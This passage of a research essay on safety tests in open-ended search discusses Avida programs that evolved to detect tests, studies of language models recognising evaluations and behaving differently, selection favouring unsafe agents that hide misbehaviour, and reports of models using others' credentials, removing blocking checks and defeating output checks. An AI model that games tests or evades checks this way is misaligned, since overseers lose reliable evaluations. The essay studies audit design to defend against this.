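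Replication rates held steady at first, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise. He discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The programs had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating during the test, but they copied themselves quickly everywhere else.

His first fix was to draw the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because the programs now performed the helpful computations only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and about half of the organisms like it then replicated faster in the main environment. Repeating the test would have helped only partly. About one in a thousand of these programs would pass ten independent trials, but a program that performed the computations one time in ten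 would still pass all ten 35 per cent of the time.

Ofria eventually fixed the problem by measuring replication rates outside the test environment. He tracked them along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors.

Mutation produced some programs that happened to respond differently to the test inputs, and those had more descendants, though none had to understand that it was being tested. This required that the test differ detectably from the main environment and that the forbidden behaviour give an advantage outside the test. Basic MCNS doesn't meet the second requirement, because a single trial determines both whether a candidate passes and how novel it is. But a designer can easily recreate the Avida situation by running a safety test in one environment and then choosing parents by their benchmark scores in another.

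Measuring safety in the same trial that determines a candidate's success avoids the problem, much as Ofria's last repair did. This method still detects forbidden behaviour only when it happens, so a robot that works near people would also need an emergency stop.

### Language models that recognise tests

The Avida programs needed generations of selection to respond to one fixed set of inputs, but language models can often recognise a test without such selection. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score was the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies scored higher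 than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones by a model's internal activity, scoring above 0.7 in all six models covered.

These results measure whether models can tell the difference, but not whether they act on it. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, researchers at OpenAI, compared how six models behaved in a test of respecting warnings and in similar cases from real use of Codex, the company's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones. Yet they respected the warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly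 guessed the test's purpose, and 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions.

Recognising a test can therefore also make a safe candidate fail. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing them. But this helps little in setting a minimal criterion, because a pass/fail threshold depends on the absolute level, which was off by up to 37 points.

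Other evidence is more worrying. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that offers a chance to cheat, with and without a line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of attempts, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

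Anthropic audited its model Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read a model's internal activity. The company reported that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models (quoted in cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic does acknowledge that the model's frequent suspicion of being tested makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

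*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites contrary evidence from Knecht and colleagues, in which reasoning models' statements that they were under test had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Models' ability to recognise tests is well established, but its effect on their behaviour seems to vary between models in both size and direction.

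A self-modifying coding agent has also defeated a check on its own output. A search over such agents could make the problem worse, because selection favours unsafe agents that hide their behaviour over unsafe agents that don't. Suppose that two lines of agents both misbehave in 20 per cent of real uses, and that one of them recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves well in those. It then fails only 4 per cent of tests. If each generation has to pass one test, that line has a 44 per cent chance of lasting 20 generations, and the other has a chance of about 1 per cent. (A line that is really safe would always survive, so the advantage is only over other unsafe lines.)

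### How to run an audit

An audit looks for false passes among candidates that have already passed. It has four parts:

1. Write another safety test, and keep its cases and results out of the selection process.
2. Run it under varied conditions.
3. Sort the passing candidates by kind of behaviour, and sample from every kind.
4. Save the whole state of the search at some point, continue it several times with different random numbers, and audit each continuation.

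The hidden test should measure the same property by different means. If the selection test uses the robot's own camera, the audit could use a camera on the ceiling, which would catch the robot that looks up. Another set of trials with the robot's camera would repeat the original mistake. If the candidates are programs, the hidden cases also have to be stored where the programs can't read or delete them.

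Varying the conditions guards against candidates that rely on some regularity in the test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes simulated animals that were supposed to learn which objects were poisonous. The experimenters always alternated food and poison, so networks evolved that ignored the objects and ate every other one. Randomizing the order solved the problem. For language models, the auditor can also run the same task with and without a sign that it is a test, as peralice did. If the results differ greatly, the test is a poor guide to ordinary use.

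A test that resembles real use is better still. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. The new models suspected a test about as often as they did in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. When the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by at least half, the method had predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time.

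The method can still be badly wrong. It predicted that one kind of cheating by GPT-5.4 would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. OpenAI also warns that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal that a situation is artificial. In open-ended search, a new kind of candidate may also have no predecessor whose real use an auditor could replay.

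Sorting candidates by kind ensures that rare kinds get attention. The auditor should try a behaviour description that the search did not use, because an unsafe kind may look identical to a safe one under the search's own description. If that description records only where a robot stopped, for example, it won't distinguish robots that went round a person from robots that knocked the person over.

Auditors can also search for failures directly instead of sampling. OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing time to look for misbehaviour in a model, and the agents change the task and the environment after each attempt. The misbehaviour they found included models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress. This is a good way to find failures that are too rare for sampling to catch, but it can't show how common they are, because the agents look for conditions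 that produce them.

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed continuing a search several times from a saved point to study how predictable open-ended searches are. The same method helps explain where a false pass came from. If nine out of ten continuations produce the false pass, the test or the population at the saved point probably makes it likely. If only one does, chance played a larger part. Repeating this from earlier points can show roughly when the false pass became likely.

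### What a clean audit shows

Suppose an auditor tests $n$ independently drawn candidates and none fails. If a fraction $p$ of them were unsafe and the audit always detected it, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, with 95 per cent confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 3,000 random samples, the bound is about 0.1 per cent. This applies to the population as a whole, in the proportions in which the auditor sampled it, and it says little about a rare kind. If the auditor draws random passers in the constructed example, each unsafe kind holds 0.025 per cent of them, so 3,000 draws have a 47 per cent chance of missing any particular one. (They would find about 30 unsafe candidates altogether, so the audit would not be clean.)

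The auditor could instead use the same 3,000 trials to test 30 candidates from each of the 100 kinds. A kind whose members are all unsafe would then fail on its first trial. But if all 30 trials of a kind are clean, the share of its members that are unsafe could still be as high as about 10 per cent.

| Trials, all clean | Total | Bound on the average rate | Bound on each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
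| Random sample | 3,000 | 0.1%, weighted by how common each kind is | Little or none for rare kinds |
| 30 from each of 100 kinds | 3,000 | 0.1%, with all kinds weighted equally | 10% |
| 300 from each of 100 kinds | 30,000 | 0.01%, with all kinds weighted equally | 1% |
| 3,000 from each of 100 kinds | 300,000 | 0.001%, with all kinds weighted equally | 0.1% |

The two bounds for 30 trials per kind are consistent. If one kind in a hundred fails 10 per cent of the time and the others never fail, the average failure rate over all kinds is 0.1 per cent. Someone who plans to use only one kind of candidate has to rely on the weaker bound of 10 per cent, and reducing it to 0.1 per cent takes a hundred times as many trials.

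When some kinds do fail, an auditor should be more cautious about the kinds that passed every trial. If each of the 100 kinds had a one-in-ten chance of failing any given trial, about four would still pass all 30 trials. An auditor who kept only those four would have picked them by luck, and should test them on new cases before relying on them.

All these bounds assume independent samples. Thirty candidates that descend from the same recent parent may be near-copies, and testing them all would then be much like testing one candidate thirty times. Candidates from a single run also share a history, so to estimate how often a search produces a certain kind of failure at all, the auditor has to count runs. If ten runs continued from a saved point show no such failure, up to 26 per cent of continuations from that point could still plausibly produce it, however many candidates the auditor tested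 in each.

The bounds also assume that the audit detects every failure. If it detects only a fraction $s$ of them, the bound becomes about $3/(sn)$. If candidates recognise the audit 80 per cent of the time and then behave well, $s$ is at most 0.2, and 3,000 clean trials give a bound of about 0.5 per cent instead of 0.1. If they always recognise it, a clean audit gives no bound. The auditor seldom knows $s$. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. More trials reduce sampling uncertainty but don't change $s$.

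A clean audit also covers only the kinds of candidate that existed at the time. Each new kind the search finds needs its own 30 trials, or 300, before anyone can draw even this limited conclusion about it. The total number of trials therefore keeps growing as long as the search produces new kinds.

### Feeding the results back into the search

Deleting the unsafe candidates an audit finds and then continuing the search makes the hidden test part of selection. The test can then no longer measure how many false passes remain.

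In the constructed example, suppose the hidden test detects 36 of the 40 unsafe kinds. Deleting those leaves 60 safe kinds and 4 unsafe ones, so the unsafe share falls from 40 to about 6 per cent. But if the auditor repeats the hidden test, it will find no failures, because it can't detect the 4 unsafe kinds that remain. If the search continues under both tests, any unsafe kind it adds will also be one that both tests miss.

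Training a language model differs from evolutionary selection, but both keep whatever does well on the test, so experiments on training raise a similar difficulty. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes an effort with OpenAI to train two models not to act covertly. Over 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini, although the training had targeted only one type of covert behaviour. After training, the models also more often mentioned that they were being tested. The rate rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent of cases in o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 per cent in o4-mini. The researchers think this awareness probably accounts for part of the improvement. The training may therefore have removed much of the covert behaviour and also made the rest harder to measure.

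Audit results can also leak back into the search through people. Suppose that a designer restarts the search with new settings whenever an audit finds a problem, and that each run has a 30 per cent chance of a clean audit by luck alone. Within ten runs, the chance of at least one clean audit is 97 per cent. The designer has then used the hidden test for selection, even though no program did. Anyone who reports a clean audit should also report how many runs came before it.

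A designer has to act on what an audit finds, since nobody should keep using a candidate known to be unsafe, so each hidden test will eventually need replacing. When an audit finds a false pass, the designer stops the search, works out why the candidate passed, and corrects the selection test, as Ofria did when he changed what he measured. The search can then restart from a point saved before the false pass appeared, if there is one. The old hidden test can join the selection test, much as OpenAI turns its audit findings into fixed tests, and the next audit needs a new hidden test that has played no part in selection. The new test should also use a different method, because two tests that rely on the same sensor or the same simulated tools will tend to miss the same candidates.

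## Using human approval as the test

A person who looks at a candidate can object to problems that the author of a prewritten test did not foresee. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that people could make open-ended search safer by selecting parents, changing the incentives during a run, or stopping an agent before it causes harm. They warn that this may be far too expensive, and that researchers first need to find out which kinds of human input help most.

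### "Is this acceptable?" and "Which is best?"

Human approval is a minimal criterion only when the judge is asked whether each candidate is acceptable, rather than which is best. Suppose a judge sees five walking robots that all kick bystanders. The judge can reject all five if asked whether each is acceptable, but has to choose one to reproduce if asked which is best. If all five are harmless, the judge can approve them all, whereas choosing the best leaves four out.

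On the website Picbreeder, people bred pictures by picking the ones they liked. *QD-Rec* (2026) notes that vision-language models, which take images as well as text, replace the human users in a replication that *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes. The prompt requires a model to pick one or several images as parents in each generation and one image to publish at the end. The public archive therefore gets an image even if every image in the last generation is poor.

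Comparisons can't be turned into approval by collecting more of them. Systems that learn from comparisons usually give each candidate $x$ a score $r(x)$ and assume that people prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}.$$

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73 that the first candidate is preferred. Scores of 102 and 101, or −98 and −99, give the same probability because only the difference matters. Two excellent candidates can therefore produce the same comparisons as two dreadful ones, so someone still has to set the threshold for what is acceptable.

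A judge's standard for approval can change during a search. Woolley and Stanley (2014), in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*, expect this and see it as an advantage because it lets people pursue unplanned discoveries. In a safety test it is a weakness, because a judge who has seen a hundred alarming robots may find a mildly alarming one acceptable. Mixing in a few old candidates with known verdicts would show whether the judge has become more lenient.

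### Four designs and what they cost

Each run of the 2010 experiments could evaluate 500,000 candidates. One person judging them all at five seconds each would need about 694 hours, or more than 17 working weeks. That pace is reasonable for simple material. Hussonnois and colleagues took an hour to label 1,400 pairs of routes through their room with hazards, or about 2.6 seconds a pair. But they knew the task well, and nobody could judge a coding agent that fast.

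Money may be less of an obstacle than attention. Ding, Zhang and colleagues paid online workers one cent per evaluation of generated images in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023). At that rate, 500,000 judgements would cost $5,000. Woolley and Stanley cite an estimate that people typically last 10 to 20 generations before they tire. With 12 candidates on screen per generation, one session covers at most 240 candidates, so a full run would need more than 2,000 sessions. Lehman and Miikkulainen bought judgements from online workers to get around this fatigue in *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets*, but they were evolving attractive images, where a careless answer does little harm.

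There are several ways to ask for fewer judgements. The figures below again assume 500,000 candidates and five seconds a judgement.

| Design | Judgements | Hours | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto on each candidate | 500,000 | 694 | Tired or hurried judges |
| Veto on whole lines of descent, with one member of each of ten families reviewed every 20 generations | 500 | 0.7 | A bad line can breed between reviews |
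| Approval of samples, ten from every batch of 100 | 50,000 | 69 | Bad candidates that nobody sampled |
| Model trained on human judgements, with a cut-off | 5,000 | 7 | Candidates unlike the training examples |

A human veto on each candidate works as an ordinary minimal criterion, as long as no candidate reproduces before someone has looked at it. The designer also has to decide what happens when the judge gives no answer. An overworked judge loosens the test if candidates may reproduce unless someone objects, and halts the search if they need explicit approval. Running the automatic tests first saves a good deal of time, since people then review only the candidates that pass.

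The second design needs few human judgements because each veto removes a candidate together with its relatives. It also needs a rule for how far back through the candidate's ancestry a veto reaches. Every candidate in a search that starts from one seed belongs to the same family, so a veto that reached back to the seed would end the search. A judge can instead look for the ancestor in which the objectionable trait first appeared. If the trait has persisted ever since, a binary search over 1,000 generations finds that ancestor in about ten judgements. Because the judge checks so few candidates, the veto may also remove descendants that have lost the trait.

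When people inspect only a sample, they approve a whole batch rather than each candidate. If a tenth of a batch is unacceptable and the judge inspects ten members at random, there is about a 35 per cent chance that the judge sees nothing wrong and the whole batch reproduces, including the unacceptable members. This is tolerable when those members are ugly pictures, but not when a single one is enough to cause the harm.

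A model trained on people's yes/no answers can estimate the probability that they would approve each candidate, and the designer sets the cut-off, perhaps at 50 or 95 per cent. The model will make mistakes, and the search may find them, as it does with any fixed test. A sensible compromise is to have people judge the candidates near the cut-off and those unlike the model's training examples, although a search for novelty could produce many of the second kind.

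### How many judges must agree

People make mistakes, so a designer may want several judges. Suppose that each of five judges independently approves a candidate with probability $p$, and that the candidate needs at least $k$ approvals. It passes with probability

$$\sum_{j=k}^{5} \binom{5}{j} p^j (1-p)^{5-j}.$$

The table takes an acceptable candidate, which each judge approves with probability 0.8, and an unacceptable one, which each judge approves with probability 0.2.

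| Approvals needed | Acceptable candidate passes | Unacceptable candidate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 67% |
| 2 | 99% | 26% |
| 3 (majority) | 94% | 6% |
| 4 | 74% | 0.7% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 33% | 0.03% |

The judges and their opinions are the same in every row. Moving from a majority to unanimity lowers the pass rate for good candidates from 94 to 33 per cent, so the voting rule sets the strictness of the test and affects the search just as the colour threshold did in Chromaria. For its line to keep its numbers, an acceptable candidate needs, on average, more than three equally acceptable offspring under unanimity, but only slightly more than one under a majority rule.

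A search can also produce near-copies of a candidate that the judges have already rejected. If 50 near-copies of the unacceptable candidate come up and the judges decide each case afresh, the chance that at least one passes is about 95 per cent under a majority rule and 1.6 per cent under unanimity. A majority rule that looks reliable for one decision is therefore unreliable when the population keeps producing similar candidates. Applying the earlier rejection to near-copies would fix this, if the program can recognise them.

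All these figures assume independent judges. Five people who watch the same misleading video may all make the same mistake, and then requiring unanimity adds little. Five full sets of judgements also take about 3,470 hours, although under unanimity the program can stop at the first rejection, which lowers the average for an acceptable candidate to about 3.4 judgements.

### The nearest experiments

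No published experiment seems to use human approval purely as a pass/fail test in an open-ended search, though one may exist under another name. In all the best-known combinations of human judgement and divergent search, people provide something other than pass/fail approval.

Woolley and Stanley let people steer a search for robots that could solve Lehman and Stanley's mazes. The screen showed the paths of 12 robots at a time. The user marked the promising robots, then chose whether to breed them once, run novelty search from them in the background until it found a new set of robots, or optimise them for the goal. Six people who already knew evolutionary algorithms each produced five solutions to each of two mazes.

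| Method | Evaluations, medium maze | Evaluations, hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| People with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| People without novelty search | 12,741 | 24,447 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Objective with the route marked out | 22,594 | 26,954 |

The people had an advantage because they could see the whole maze. Woolley and Stanley address this in the last row, where the score rewarded robots for passing points along the correct route, and the search was still much slower. People helped by novelty search made only about 30 choices per solution and finished in five to seven minutes on average. Without it, they needed about 149 operations on the medium maze and 1,180 on the hard one.

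That is an encouragingly small amount of human input, but the 30 choices are not 30 approvals. Every marked robot can become a parent, as in a pass/fail test, but the user marks it by comparing it with the others on the screen. A user who picks a robot from a dull set might pass over it in a better one. The same applies to the design tool in *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (Sfikas and Liapis, 2023), where the user picks from a few alternatives and the search moves towards designs like the chosen one.

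Ding and colleagues learn a measure of difference from human judgments. A judge sees three items and decides which of the last two is more like the first, and a model learns from these answers to place similar items close together. MAP-Elites uses those positions as its grid, while a separate objective decides which item is best in each cell. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) uses the same idea. A judge could answer all of these questions honestly without finding any of the items acceptable.

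Very little of the feedback came directly from people during a run. A formula supplied 1,000 answers for a robot arm and 200 for a maze, and a model trained on human judgements supplied 10,000 for images. On the arm, the new method scored 72.5 out of 100 for quality and variety combined, compared with 74.8 when the search used the true measure of difference and 53.0 for the best method that learned without feedback. The new method still beat the methods that learned without feedback when a fifth of the answers were flipped at random. Online workers comparing sets of images preferred the new method's in 58.4 per cent of cases and the highest-scoring images from ordinary generation in 31.9 per cent.

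Two of these results would matter to someone building a learned judge of approval. One is that spreading the same number of answers over the run, instead of collecting them all at the start, raised the arm's score from 54.5 to 72.5, which suggests that judgements of early candidates go out of date. The other is that a program needs learned similarity to apply one rejection to near-copies.

Hussonnois and colleagues asked for a ranking, in which a judge sees two routes and says which is better. Their method uses these answers in a weighted sum with no cut-off. With only 40 answers, the skills matched people's preferences about as poorly as those of a method that ignored preferences. In one test, the researchers replaced the usual formula with a model trained on their own 1,400 labels, and the results were similar but noisier.

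*Controlled Diversity with Preference*, the same group's earlier method, does have a threshold. It scales the learned preference score to between 0 and 1 and looks for skills only in states that score at least $\beta$. The judges only compare routes, and the designer picks $\beta$ afterwards. For a simulated animal that was supposed to run backwards, speeds varied more at $\beta = 0.5$ than at higher or lower values. The method also rewards the robot for exploring high-scoring states, so a higher score counts for more even above the cut-off.

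The closest approach to approval is in Hagg, Asteroth and Bäck (2019), *Modeling User Selection in Quality Diversity*. The user divides the designs found so far into those worth pursuing and the rest. The program places all of them on a two-dimensional map of similarity. For a new design, it measures the distance $\delta_S$ to the nearest selected design and $\delta_{\bar S}$ to the nearest deselected one, and lowers the objective score $f$ to

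$$f' = f\left(1 - w\,\frac{\delta_S}{\delta_S + \delta_{\bar S}}\right),$$

where $w$ sets the weight of the penalty. With $f = 10$, $w = 0.5$ and distances of 1 and 3, the new score is 8.75. So a yes/no decision goes in, but what comes out is a graded penalty. Hagg and colleagues considered a simple threshold and decided against it because the map distorts distances. They also keep a penalised design if its niche has no other, on the grounds that early in a project an engineer would rather see a doubtful option than none. A minimal criterion would leave that niche empty. Their evaluation used fixed rules in place of users.

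| Study | What the judge supplies | Source of any cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Woolley and Stanley | A choice among the robots on screen | None |
| Ding and colleagues | A measure of difference | None |
| Hussonnois and colleagues | A ranking of two routes | None |
| *Controlled Diversity with Preference* | A ranking of two routes | The designer |
| Hagg and colleagues | A split into selected and deselected | None, because the split becomes a penalty |

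An experiment on approval itself would be fairly easy to run. It could use Woolley and Stanley's set-up, but with users marking every robot as acceptable or not, with no limit on how many go in either group. Novelty search would then choose among the acceptable ones.

### Ugly intermediates and divided judges

Picbreeder's users took 74 generations to reach a picture of a skull and 106 to reach a car, each time through a chain of people building on one another's images. Woolley and Stanley had earlier found that the same algorithm could not reproduce such images when given them as goals. The users picked what interested them, and so evidently kept intermediate images that did not look much like the final picture. A judge deciding whether each image was an acceptable picture of a skull would presumably have rejected nearly all of them.

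The remedy is to decide separately whether the search may build on a result and whether people may use it. A judge can refuse to publish a blotchy image and still let it serve as a parent for new images. Woolley and Stanley give a similar example with walking robots, where a person can see that a leg movement is promising even though the robot falls over. The separation works less well for safety, because a dangerous parent, unlike an ugly one, might harm someone.

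Judges may reject a candidate because their values differ, whereas the voting table assumes that each rejection of a good candidate is a mistake that more judges would correct. Suppose 60 per cent of people always approve a certain candidate, perhaps a satirical image of a religious figure, and 40 per cent always reject it. A random panel of five would then pass it 68 per cent of the time under majority rule and 8 per cent of the time if approval had to be unanimous. The result depends on who is on the panel, even though no judge has made a mistake. A larger panel makes the majority verdict more predictable, but only because the 60 per cent then almost always outvote the 40 per cent.

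When candidates affect only the people who choose them, each group can run its own branch of the search with its own test. Ding and colleagues also mention serving individual tastes instead of an average as a reason to seek variety. Separate branches don't help when one group's candidates can harm another. The designer then has to decide whose objection counts as a veto, which is a political decision that no voting formula makes easier. The written criterion should at least state this decision, because a designer who simply hires five convenient judges makes it without noticing.

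### Rejecting what nobody understands

Judges will also meet candidates they can neither approve nor reject. Ecoffet and colleagues expect this to be common if open-ended search starts to design new kinds of neural network. Existing methods for explaining networks often need manual work and are suited to particular designs, and neuroscientists still haven't worked out how the human brain operates. Even a moderately complex new architecture might take enormous effort to understand.

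The main argument for rejecting candidates by default when judges can't understand them is that letting them pass makes the search favour obscurity. Suppose judges can recognise half of the unacceptable candidates but can't understand the other half. If the candidates they can't understand pass, those are the only unacceptable ones that breed. Rejecting them by default instead favours lineages that people can understand. Wrongly rejecting a candidate also tends to be easier to correct than wrongly approving one, since a search can often produce the candidate again but some harms can't be undone.

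However, open-ended search aims to find things nobody has thought of, which judges are least likely to understand. A judge can understand very little in five seconds, so default rejection at that speed would exclude almost everything new. If 1 per cent of 500,000 candidates each needed an hour of expert study, that would take 5,000 hours, about seven times as long as a five-second look at all 500,000. Default rejection may also favour candidates that look familiar. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that researchers were unsure for many years what deep neural networks could achieve, and a strict panel might have rejected them.

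That last example is weaker than it looks, because people doubted whether neural networks would be useful. Not seeing the point of a candidate gives a judge little reason to reject it, while not knowing what it might do is a much better reason. A judge can also limit what a candidate can do without knowing how it works. For example, hardly anyone could explain why a particular evolved network turns a simulated robot left, but at worst the robot ends up in the wrong part of a maze.

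The default for a candidate that judges can't assess should probably depend, as it does for failed candidates, on whether a simulation contains all the possible harm. If it does, the candidate can breed, and people can study it later if its descendants turn out to matter. If not, rejection is the better default, even though it limits the search to what people can currently assess. Where storage is safe, the program can keep the candidate without breeding from it until somebody understands it. The program should always record "can't tell" separately from "no". If the share of "can't tell" climbs from 2 to 40 per cent during a run, the search is producing things faster than its judges can learn to assess them, and a simple count of rejections would not show this.
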